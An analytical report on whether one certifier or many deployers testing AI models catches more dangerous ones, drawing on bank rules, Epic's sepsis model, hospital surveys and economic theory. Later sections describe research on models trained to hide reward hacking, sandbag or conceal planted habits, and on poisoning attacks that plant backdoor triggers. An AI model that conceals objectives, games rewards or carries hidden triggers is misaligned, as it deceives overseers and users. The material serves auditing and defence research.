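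A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic models because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves each bank to work out suitable controls for itself. A bank that buys a credit-scoring formula therefore gets several pages on how to validate it, but a bank that connects GLM-5.2 to its customers gets no such instructions. The exclusion makes some sense, because a bank can compare a credit score with whether the borrower repaid, but has no similar outcome for checking a chatbot's answer about mortgage terms. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that banks' general duties to manage risk still apply to these tools, and that the agencies plan to ask for public input on AI, including generative and agentic models.

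PYMNTS's *White House AI Tests Could Become a New Trust Signal for Banks* (2026) suggests that banks could come to treat the government's voluntary testing scheme as something like a seal of inspection. The scheme measures hacking ability against a classified threshold, so it would not help banks judge what a model tells customers about their mortgages.

### The sepsis alarm

Medicine has better public evidence on what a deployer's test can find, largely from one study. Sepsis is a runaway response to infection that can kill within days, and early antibiotics help. Epic Systems, the largest US supplier of electronic health records, offers a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of developing sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model, but *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) noted that nobody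 had adequately evaluated how well it identified patients with sepsis.

Researchers at the University of Michigan's hospital compared the scores that Epic's sepsis model had produced during 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019 with what happened to the patients. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%. At an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model would have raised an alert in 6,971 stays, or 18%, and only 843 of those involved sepsis. It would therefore have missed 1,709 cases, or 67%, and about seven in eight of its alerts would have been false. Only 183 alerts were for patients with sepsis whose doctors had not given antibiotics in time, the cases where an alert could have helped most.

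Those figures depend on the threshold, but the researchers also reported the area under the curve, which does not. This is the chance that a randomly chosen stay with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen stay without it. A coin toss would give 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 to its customers, and the Michigan researchers found 0.63.

Much of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis isn't wrong, but that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes alone, which he considers imprecise and not what matters to patients. A certifier that accepted Epic's definition would probably have confirmed Epic's number. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study, mainly because the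 researchers had left out the tuning a hospital should do before switching the model on. That complaint is itself an argument for testing locally.

The model's performance also varies from hospital to hospital. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later study by researchers from three universities. The researchers found that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, which are presumably the hospitals that most wanted a sepsis alarm. In 2022 Epic revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

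Michigan's test found a real problem, but only after hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model. Running the test and publishing the result also took a university hospital with its own statisticians.

### Central laboratories or repeated local tests

One response was to propose laboratories that would test health AI for everybody. In *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories*, Shah, Halamka and colleagues (2024) observed that the United States had plenty of guidelines but no public, nationwide way to evaluate models objectively and continuously. Mayo Clinic Platform (2024) counted more than 200 published suggestions for how to report an algorithm's performance. A laboratory could test a model once, on data from many hospitals, and a 25-bed hospital without a statistician could read the result. Applied Clinical Trials' *Increased Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*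 notes that Shah and colleagues wanted to start with a few laboratories trying different approaches. They also considered alternatives, including commercial and government-run laboratories.

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *All models are local*, had already argued for the opposite emphasis. They think hospitals put too much faith in external validation, a test on data from somewhere other than where the developers built the model. A good result at three hospitals describes those three, at that time. In the published version, *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* (2023), they add that researchers rarely go on to study whether a model is useful in practice, so the external test ends up as the final exam. They want each hospital to test a model on its own patients before switching it on, and to keep retesting for as long as it runs. (The Michigan study has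 "external validation" in its title, but for Michigan's own doctors it was a local test.)

Nigam Shah of Stanford and Michael Pencina of Duke helped write both papers, and a hospital with enough money could follow the advice in both. The disagreement between the papers matters when a hospital can afford only one kind of test.

Youssef and colleagues seem to be right about accuracy, since a single national verdict will be wrong somewhere if a model's performance varies between hospitals as the sepsis alarm's did. But local testing needs more cases than small hospitals have. The 2,552 sepsis cases at Michigan put the model's detection rate at 33%, give or take about two percentage points. With a year's data, a hospital that has 70 cases a year would know only that the rate was between about 22% and 44%. That is enough to reject a supplier's claim of 60%, but not to detect a drop from 33% to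 28%.

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems and technology companies, took up the laboratory plan. CHAI's *Building Trust in Health AI* describes a network of certified, independent laboratories. Some Republicans in Congress objected that large companies in the coalition could end up judging their smaller competitors. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms* reports that it took 16 months to certify the first provider, a partnership that uses software from BeeKeeperAI to test models on data from two medical schools, Mount Sinai's in New York and Morehouse in Atlanta. The partnership can measure performance on a nationally representative set of patients, but it can't do local validation for a health system, so a hospital that reads its results still has to do the local validation Youssef and colleagues describe. CHAI has since worked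 with the Joint Commission on guidance for how hospitals should choose and monitor AI, which relies more on the hospital's own judgment.

Recurring local validation has been better received as advice. The bank regulators recommend much the same practice, which they call ongoing monitoring, and the American College of Radiology's assessors will look for it in 2027. These recommendations don't show how many hospitals do it.

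### Which hospitals test

In a 2025 *Health Affairs* article, Nong and colleagues found that 61% of US hospitals that used predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias, meaning whether the errors fall more heavily on some groups of patients. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models* adds that hospitals that had built their own models tested more often than those that took an algorithm from their record supplier, as hospitals using the Epic alarm did.

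Newer figures look better, partly because they include hospitals that tested only some of their models. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that, among hospitals using predictive AI in 2024, 82% had tested at least some of it for accuracy, 74% had tested for bias, and 79% had checked it after launch. For hospitals that tested all or most of their models, the figures were 71%, 57% and 58%. The accuracy and bias figures for this group were up from 63% and 44% a year earlier. These averages include wide differences between hospitals.

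| Hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 | Tested all or most models for accuracy | Tested all or most models for bias |
|---|---|---|
| In a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% |
| Critical access (small and remote) | 59% | 47% |
| All other than critical access | 74% | 60% |
| For-profit | 83% | 83% |
| Government-owned | 53% | 43% |

Only 37% of independent hospitals used predictive AI, compared with 86% of hospitals in a system. Some of the independent hospitals that didn't use it may have sensibly declined tools they couldn't check, though they probably rejected some good ones too.

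Even the favorable figures need some caution. About half of the hospitals that received the questionnaire answered it, usually through the chief information officer, and 15% of respondents did not know whether anyone had tested the models for accuracy. The questions did not cover how thorough the testing was or whether a hospital had ever dropped a model because of it. A hospital that made one quick comparison and a hospital that repeated the Michigan study could both tick "all models". The survey also covers only predictive AI, such as the sepsis alarm, and not AI-written discharge letters, which are harder to assess because there is seldom a single right answer.

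### Hiring a tester in Singapore

A deployer without the staff to test AI can pay someone else to do it, and Singapore has tried to find out how well that works for generative AI. In February 2025, the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. According to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, the pilot matched 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, from Singapore and eight other places.

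The testers assessed whole applications, because most other testing looks only at the underlying model. A hospital's letter-writing system also includes the program that fetches the notes, the instructions to the model, and the software that files the result, and any of them can fail. The organisers concluded that deployers should first work out which risks matter in their setting, since an error rate that is acceptable for a shop's chatbot may be far too high for a clinic. They also found that almost nobody had suitable test data ready, so the testers had to make it.

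Automation did not remove much of the work. EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, reports that the organisers found human experts essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results. That makes outside testing expensive for the small organisations that most need it. The organisations that joined were presumably more careful than average, and the pilot did not measure how many dangerous applications the testers would have caught or missed. It produced a voluntary starter kit for businesses and a permanent successor, which the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) dates to July 2025. By 2026 the AI Verify Foundation was presenting accreditation as the stage after testing.

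### Why companies pick the models they do

Deployers also consider price, speed and convenience, and sometimes put them well ahead of safety. The fullest recent account comes from the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. In November 2026, after seven months of document requests and briefings, they reported on how Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere use Chinese open-weight models. They concluded that companies choose these models because they are cheap, are easy to adapt and perform nearly as well as the best American systems, and that no American developer offers an open-weight model that matches them on price and quality.

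Airbnb uses customised versions of Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, for an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. In an April letter, the House Homeland Security Committee quoted Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, as saying the company relied on Qwen because it was "fast and cheap". Fortune (2026) reports that Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, halved its AI spending by moving more employees to Chinese models, including Z.ai's GLM series. A million tokens of output, roughly 750,000 words, cost $50 with Anthropic's Fable, $4.40 with GLM-5.2 and $0.87 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

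By several accounts, deployers pay less attention to security. The Wire China (2025) found that worries about geopolitics and cybersecurity came second to cost, efficiency and ease of use. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) quotes Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, predicting that companies will "ignore security and safety issues in pursuit of a lower front end cost".

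That seems too harsh, at least for Airbnb. The company runs Qwen on servers in the United States, and the chairmen accept that this greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data directly to China. DoorDash's engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, so they did some comparing. But the chairmen doubt that ordinary evaluations can detect all the ways in which these models' behaviour and security might differ. The chairmen chose their three companies as illustrations, and they want Chinese models out of federal contract work and the riskier parts of critical infrastructure, so their account of the dangers is partly an argument for that policy. Their account of why companies choose the models rests on what the companies told them, and is more convincing.

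Price matters most to companies that use models in bulk. If each of Airbnb's exchanges took 500 tokens of output, they would cost about $2,000 a day with Fable and $176 with GLM-5.2. The hospital's 20,000 letters, at 1,000 tokens each, would cost $1,000 a year with Fable and $88 with GLM-5.2. Both sums are small compared with the cost of 100 hours of doctors' time, so the hospital would save far more by skipping the trial than by choosing the cheaper model.

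## In theory, would one certifier or many deployers miss fewer dangerous models?

A hospital that doesn't test a model itself may still avoid a dangerous one if other hospitals test it and share their findings, or if one competent body tests it for everyone. Economists and philosophers studied this choice long before models like GLM-5.2 were available. Their results favour the certifier for some dangers and the deployers for others, but those results depend on assumptions that may not hold for AI testing.

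### One refusal or one approval

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared two ways of screening projects in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every screener approves it. In a polyarchy, a project goes ahead if any one screener approves it, even if others have already rejected it. A hierarchy therefore accepts fewer bad projects than a polyarchy but rejects more good ones.

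Deployers who judge models separately form a polyarchy. Suppose each of ten hospitals would refuse a dangerous model 30% of the time. The chance that all ten refuse it is 0.3^10, about six in a million, so at least one hospital will almost certainly accept it. If all ten had to approve a model before any of them could use it, they would approve the dangerous one only 0.7^10, or 2.8%, of the time.

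How much a deployer's refusal helps depends on the danger. A model that garbles bilingual notes harms patients only at the hospitals that adopt it, so each hospital that refuses it protects its own patients. But if the danger is, for example, an agent that breaks out of its user's network and attacks other companies, one careless adopter can cause that harm even if every other deployer refuses the model.

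People with good intentions can still cause harm when each of them can act alone. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows this with a simple model. Each person wants to act only if it benefits everyone, estimates the benefit with an independent random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the true benefit is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a lone decision-maker wrongly goes ahead 16% of the time. With N people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.84^N, which is about half for four people and 82% for ten.

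Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should demand stronger evidence before acting, hold a majority vote, or leave the decision to one person. Even an arbitrary rule such as "the tallest decides" removes the group's bias towards acting. A certifier with the power to block a model is a single decider of this kind, and nothing corrects a single decider's mistakes. National law also stops at the border, so if one country blocks a model and another allows it, the more permissive country decides for both whenever the harm can spread.

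The curse also works in reverse, when any one member of a group can veto something good. If a model needed approval from ten certifiers, and each independently refused 10% of safe models by mistake, nearly two thirds of safe models would fail to get all ten approvals.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their advice, since much progress came from people who defied their peers. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply on an online forum, makes this its main objection. One answer is that most people used to be too deferential, so a push toward independence did some good. That reasoning seems to apply less to companies that choose AI models mainly on price, since excessive caution is probably not their main fault.

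### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 models come on the market and 20 of them are dangerous. A certifier catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly refuses 10% of the safe ones. It therefore passes 4 dangerous models and 882 safe ones, so about 0.45% of the models it passes are dangerous, compared with 2% of all models. Its refusals are much less reliable. It refuses 16 dangerous models and 98 safe ones, so about six in seven refusals are mistakes.

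A single deployer's test is weaker. It catches 30% of dangerous models and wrongly refuses 10% of safe ones. About 1.6% of the models that pass are dangerous.

Now suppose ten deployers test a model independently and tell each other about every alarm. They agree in advance how many alarms will make all of them refuse it.

| Who decides | Dangerous models caught | Safe models refused | Chance that a passed model is dangerous |
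|---|---|---|---|
| One certifier | 80% | 10% | 0.45% |
| Ten deployers, refusing on one alarm | 97% | 65% | 0.17% |
| Ten deployers, refusing on two alarms | 85% | 26% | 0.41% |
| Ten deployers, refusing on three alarms | 62% | 7% | 0.83% |

Ten weak tests can therefore catch more dangerous models than one good test, but they also refuse many more safe ones. For every 1,000 models, moving from the certifier to the two-alarm rule catches about one more dangerous model and refuses about 160 more safe ones. *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) likewise finds that the best level of consensus for a committee depends on how bad wrong acceptances are compared with wrong rejections, and on the cost of each extra evaluation. With the figures in the table, the certifier does better than all three pools if a miss is between about 8 and 157 times as bad as a false alarm.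 Below that range the three-alarm rule is better, and above it the one-alarm rule is.

The pool also takes more work. Ten trials of 100 hours each use 1,000 hours of doctors' time, and a certifier with that much time might catch more than 80%.

If the hospitals don't share alarms, they lose the advantage of numbers, and a dangerous model ends up in seven of the ten on average. If all ten rely on the certifier instead, the average is two, because the certifier misses one dangerous model in five and all ten then adopt it. But a dangerous model reaches all ten hospitals 20% of the time under the certifier and 2.8% of the time when they judge separately. Separate judgment therefore has an advantage if the worst outcome is all the hospitals failing at once, as when ten banks all approve the same bad loans.

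The example assumes that a model is either dangerous for everyone or safe for everyone. If GLM-5.2 works well in nine hospitals but garbles the notes in the tenth, the tenth should refuse it and the others should keep using it. A rule that bans a model whenever one hospital raises an alarm would ban it in all ten.

If 10% of models were dangerous instead of 2%, a model with the same certificate would have a 2.4% chance of being dangerous, which is higher than the risk of an untested model in the original example. So a buyer who knows how good the certifier is but not how common dangerous models are can't tell how safe a certified model is.

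### Tests with the same blind spots

If all ten hospitals run the same test, they either all flag a dangerous model or all miss it, so together they catch 30% of dangerous models instead of the 97% they would catch with independent tests. Real tests probably fall somewhere in between, and the best measurements of how much testers' errors overlap come from language models.

It matters to deployers how often models make the same mistakes, because having one model check another is much cheaper than paying doctors to do it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another set of questions, with 349 models, pairs that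 were both wrong matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. A model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked the mistakes they shared as correct.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

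n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

A panel of n judges with average correlation r is worth n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent votes. The nine AI judges had an average correlation of 0.39, so they were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. Panels of human annotators did better, with ten people worth about four to six independent votes. This suggests it is worth paying some doctors to read the letters even if an AI judge reads them too.

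If ten hospitals' tests overlapped as much as those models' errors, the ten would also be equivalent to about 2.2 independent hospitals. By a rough calculation, the one-alarm rule would then catch between 55% and 70% of dangerous models, depending on how the overlap is spread. It would refuse fewer safe models than with ten independent hospitals, since the hospitals would share false alarms as well as misses.

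The 0.39 can't be applied directly to hospitals. Doctors in different cities reading letters about different patients may overlap less than nine language models do, while hospitals that all rely on one vendor's benchmark may overlap more. A certifier that uses an AI judge can also share the blind spots of the model it is testing, and its mistake then affects everyone who relies on it.

Independence also matters less than it first appears. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for how often two checkers both accept the same false claim:

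p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are how often each checker makes that mistake individually. If two hospitals each miss 70% of dangerous models and r is 0.39, the formula gives a 57% chance that both miss the same dangerous model. That chance would still be 49% if their errors were independent, so most of it comes from how often each hospital misses dangerous models individually.

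The experiments support this. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method it rose slightly. A hospital choosing a second checker should therefore care at least as much about how accurate it is as about who made it.

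### Failures too rare for one hospital

Even a good test can miss a failure because it is too short. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons that after n cases without a failure, where n is more than about 30, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3/n at the 95% confidence level. The rule comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which for small p gives p ≈ 3/n. So even after the hospital's 300 clean letters, the true rate of dangerous mistakes could still have been as high as 1%.

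Suppose a model leaves out a critical allergy once in every million letters. The hospital would need three million letters without this error to rule out a rate that high, which would take 150 years at 20,000 letters a year. On average it would see the error once in 50 years, and it might well blame the clerk. A hundred such hospitals write two million letters a year and would see about two errors a year, but nobody would connect the two unless both hospitals reported to the same place.

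A certifier that tests before release has the same difficulty. If it checked 10,000 letters and found no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.03%, or 300 in a million. Collecting reports after release requires some central body, which is why several industries have incident-sharing schemes. That body need not certify anything.

A large deployer can sometimes handle enough exchanges on its own for a failure to appear. At 80,000 exchanges a day, Airbnb's assistant reaches three million in 38 days, though somebody at the company would still have to notice the failure.

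Testers may also be able to predict failures too rare to appear in their tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce a given bad behaviour, even when the model behaves well that time. The highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of queries grows, so the researchers can extrapolate to up to 1,000 times more queries than they tested. In principle, a few thousand test letters could then warn of failures across several million. However, the tester has to name the behaviour in advance, so a failure that nobody has imagined would still show up only in use. The test letters presumably also have to resemble the real ones.

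The rule of three can also cause false alarms. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that people should use everything they know about a rare event, and that basing decisions on a deliberately cautious upper limit can backfire. If ten similar models each made a dangerous mistake in about one letter in 5,000, a hospital would be unreasonable to treat an eleventh as though it failed once in 100 because it had checked only 300 letters. This reasoning holds only if the eleventh model resembles the others, and experience with clean models would not predict a planted trigger.

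### Waiting for somebody else to test

Pooling helps only if the hospitals run tests. Suppose the 100-hour trial costs $15,000 in doctors' time, and the result is worth $10,000 to each of ten hospitals. One trial would be worth $100,000 to them together, but no hospital would pay for it alone, and each would prefer to wait for another to do it.

Bolton and Harris (1999), in *Strategic Experimentation*, studied a general version of this problem. Several players choose repeatedly between a safe option and a risky one that they can learn about only by trying it, and they all learn from each other's attempts. Each player is tempted to let the others experiment, but also has a reason to experiment early, because a good result encourages others to join in and produce more information. This encouragement does not always occur. Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential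 Bandits*, analysed a case in which the risky option may pay off at random moments. When all players follow the same strategy and base their choices only on the current odds, a larger group does no more experimenting in total than one player would. More elaborate strategies can overcome the free-riding.

A certifier is an obvious solution to free-riding, since it runs the trial once and everyone shares the cost. But free-riding is a problem only if one hospital's results reach the others and apply to them. A search for a hidden trigger would be equally useful to everyone using the same model file, so each has a reason to leave it to someone else. A trial on one hospital's own patients is much less useful to neighbouring hospitals, which still have to run their own. If results stay private, hospitals can't free-ride, and ten of them may each pay for the same trial.

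Deployers can also go wrong by following each other. In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, Banerjee (1992) imagines 100 diners choosing between restaurants A and B. General opinion slightly favours A, giving it a 51 percent chance of being better. Each diner also has a private tip of equal quality, and 99 of the tips favour B. The one diner with a tip for A chooses first and goes to A. The second diner infers the first diner's tip, which cancels out her own, so she follows general opinion and also goes to A. She would have gone to A whatever her tip was, so the third diner learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision she did. All 100 end up at A, although their tips taken together make it almost certain that B is better.

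A hospital with a slightly worrying trial result might do the same after hearing that its neighbours had adopted the model. Banerjee shows that a group can do better if the first few people can't see each other's choices. A hospital could copy this by writing down its own verdict before asking what others chose. It could then ask for their results, which are more useful than their decisions.

Economists have doubted that herds are so common. Chari and Kehoe (2002), in *On the Robustness of Herds*, discuss the objections that herds disappear if people can choose how much to invest, not just whether to invest, or if they can see market prices. They reply that herds return once investors can choose when to act. Hospitals can choose how much to adopt a model, by starting on one ward, but their neighbours may hear only that they have adopted it. The spread of Epic's sepsis alarm looks like a herd,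 but Epic also supplied the hospitals' record systems, so convenience may explain just as much of the spread.

### Knowledge that stays on the ward

The classic argument for leaving decisions to people on the spot comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Writing about central planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place" and never reaches a central authority, because statistics average it away. A night nurse, for example, may know that one ward uses an abbreviation that looks like the name of a different drug. A national certifier couldn't include that in its test, but a trial on the ward's own letters might reveal the problem on the first day.

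Hayek conceded that well-chosen experts may be best placed to command scientific knowledge, although someone then has to choose them. Knowing whether a model can help an attacker break into a network is closer to scientific knowledge, and the nurse has no advantage there.

He also thought that people on the spot need information from elsewhere, and that prices supply it. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users economise without knowing why. But a model's price doesn't show whether it is dangerous. GLM-5.2 would cost the same whether or not somebody had planted a trigger in it. An organisation that makes its own decisions therefore needs another source of information, such as published test results or other users' reports.

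### What a paid certifier chooses to reveal

A certifier may tell buyers much less than it knows if doing so is more profitable. In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, Lizzeri (1999) found that under certain conditions a monopoly certifier profits most by revealing only whether a product meets a minimum standard, and can still keep much of the value.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose models' values to a buyer are spread evenly from $0 to $100, and each developer knows its own model's value. If the certifier passes every model whose developer pays, buyers will offer the average, $50, for a certified model and nothing for an uncertified one, because they suspect the worst. Every developer will then pay up to $50 for a certificate that gives buyers no information. If the certifier published exact values instead, its most profitable fee would be $25.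 Only developers of the better half of models would pay it, so the certifier would earn an average of $12.50 per developer.

Harbaugh and Rasmusen note in *Coarse Grades* that certifiers issuing pass/fail labels, such as the electrical goods tester Underwriters Laboratories, typically keep the exact results confidential. Lizzeri's argument does not apply to a public body like CAISI, which does not depend on developers' fees and published detailed findings on GLM-5.2. It applies better to the private assessors in the FRONTIER Act, although the Act would limit what they could withhold by requiring developers to publish a redacted report.

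Lizzeri also showed that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything, while Charlie Bullock predicts that evaluators under Anthropic's draft bill would compete to be the least bothersome. The outcomes differ because Lizzeri's buyers know what each certifier's seal is worth and pay less for a product certified by a lax one. A hospital that sees only "independently assessed" in a brochure can't tell whether the assessor was lax, so a developer selling to it has little to lose by choosing one that is.

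Pass/fail labels don't always mean that a certifier is serving itself. In *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024), sellers don't know the quality of their own goods until they pay for a test, which is probably closer to the position of AI developers. A profit-seeking certifier chooses a test and a fee that only some sellers accept. Buyers then can't distinguish a product that nobody tested from one whose seller hid a bad result. A less precise certificate can give the market more information, because more sellers buy it and disclose the result. Energy Star, a simple energy-efficiency label, covers 96% of the US dishwasher market, while only about half of US municipal bonds have a credit rating, which is much more detailed.

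Certification can also change the quality of products. In *Strategic certification and provision of quality*, Albano and Lizzeri model sellers who choose the quality of their goods. A certifier gives them a reason to raise it, although quality stays lower than it would if buyers had full information. In the worked example, this would bring the share of models that are dangerous before testing below 2%. Ten hospitals that refused a bad model could have the same effect, but only if its developer lost enough sales to care and found out why they refused it.

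## Which dangers can be seen with a deployer's access, and which need a certifier's?

A hospital that runs the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own servers can test any text input as often as it likes, inspect the model's weights and activations, and remove its safeguards. It can't read Z.ai's training data or question Z.ai's staff. A bank that rents a closed model over the internet sees little more than the model's answers. So a certifier's advantage over a deployer is smaller for open-weight models than for closed ones.

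| Access | Who usually has it | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts alone | Every user | Behaviour that some question brings out |
| Weights | Everyone, if the model is open-weight; otherwise the developer and testers it admits | Internal signals, memorised text, abilities behind the safeguards |
| Training data | The developer | Poisoned documents, if they are still there |
| The developer's staff and records | Auditors whom the developer or the law lets in | Tampering, unreported incidents, results of internal monitoring |
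| Classified expertise | Government agencies and testers they brief | Whether an ability would really help an attacker |
| Records of a particular use | The deployer | Errors on its own tasks, with its own instructions and tools |

Brundage and colleagues want auditors of leading developers to see model internals, training processes, governance records and the allocation of computing power, and to interview staff. A developer could let a few auditors read the most sensitive material on site under a strict nondisclosure agreement, but it is unlikely to offer the same access to every hospital that uses its models.

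### Help for attackers

To find out what a model could do for an attacker, a tester needs a version without safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that the two have identical weights, but Fable has extra safeguards that block some work in biology and cybersecurity. Only vetted users get direct access to Mythos, so a bank that rents Fable can't tell what the model could do without those safeguards. Anthropic also invites outside evaluators to test different versions, including some not trained to refuse harmful requests.

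Anyone can strip the safeguards from GLM-5.2, so the obstacle to testing its dangers is knowledge rather than access. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. To make that distinction, a tester has to know at which steps amateurs usually fail, and governments have good reason to keep some of that secret. A hospital pharmacist could read a model's answers without knowing whether they were textbook material or the step an amateur would be missing.

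Hacking ability is easier for outsiders to test, as Irregular did with GLM-5.2, but their tests are limited. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates that model at the company's "Critical" level, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A bank can lawfully check that only against its own systems or practice targets. A government agency can draw on knowledge of real attacks, but because the NSA's benchmark is secret, outsiders cannot judge how much this improves the test.

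### The search for a hidden objective

Planted behaviour poses a different problem, because the tester doesn't know what to look for. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 game in which Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could find such behaviour anyway. They trained a model to pursue high scores by means its trainers did not intend (reward hacking), and then trained it to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams that investigated the model with auditing tools, without being told the objective, found it. In another game, access to prompts alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

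Three out of four is encouraging, but four teams are too few to give a reliable detection rate, and a team can't repeat the exercise once it knows the answer. Later researchers therefore replaced the human auditors with AI agents. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 versions of Llama 3.3, an open-weight model with 70 billion weights, and gave each version one of 14 hidden habits, such as favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy, or faking solutions to impossible programming tasks by writing in the answers the tests expected. They trained the models not to confess. Another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each version and made ten guesses about its habit. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

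With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools raised this to between 52% and 58%, and all three used the text going into and out of the model. One wrote the start of the model's reply, one had the model continue raw text outside any conversation, and one had it write the user's side of the conversation. A second AI model supplied a wide range of prompts for each tool.

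When an investigator had the model write the user's side of conversations, the model kept inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies and found that it gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. This method revealed the habit in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, whereas ordinary conversation rarely did.

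Tools that read or alter the model's internal activity did worse. They raised the success rate from 40% to 47% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by about four percentage points on models given the stronger of two kinds of concealment training. One tool, meant to make models more honest, made them report faults they did not have, which led the investigator to follow false leads. A hospital relying on that tool might reject a safe model because of a false report.

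These results are good news for deployers of open-weight models, who can use all the best tools. An ordinary chat window doesn't give that much control over the text, so a bank that rents a closed model would depend on the developer or on an auditor with better access. But the benchmark probably makes hidden behaviours look easier to find than they are. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training of this kind leaves traces that more diffuse bad behaviour might not. The investigator also knew that every model was hiding something, whereas a hospital that searches GLM-5.2 for a week and finds nothing can't tell whether it missed a planted behaviour or there was none.

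### Hidden triggers

A hidden trigger makes the search harder still, and a few hundred poisoned documents can be enough to plant one. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into their training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger phrase, then gibberish. A hundred documents were not enough. With 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

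Gibberish output is only a nuisance, but Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned a model to obey harmful requests after a trigger, and there too the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. Nobody has shown that 250 documents would be enough for a model the size of GLM-5.2 or for a subtler kind of sabotage.

The hospital's 300 trial letters would reveal a trigger only if one of them contained it. A certifier with the training data could search that instead, but in the 13-billion-weight experiment it would have been looking for about 420,000 poisoned tokens among 260 billion. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out in *ToxScreen* that an attacker might have deleted the poisoned data, and the makers of open-weight models often don't release their training data.

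Another way to look for a backdoor is to examine the model's weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that relies on three traits of poisoned models. Their attention to the trigger is almost independent of the surrounding text. They tend to reproduce their poisoned training examples when prompted with the special markers that structure a chat. They also often react to part of the trigger as well as the whole. The scanner extracts memorised text, picks out suspicious fragments and ranks them as possible triggers. It needs the model's files but no prior knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour it sets off.

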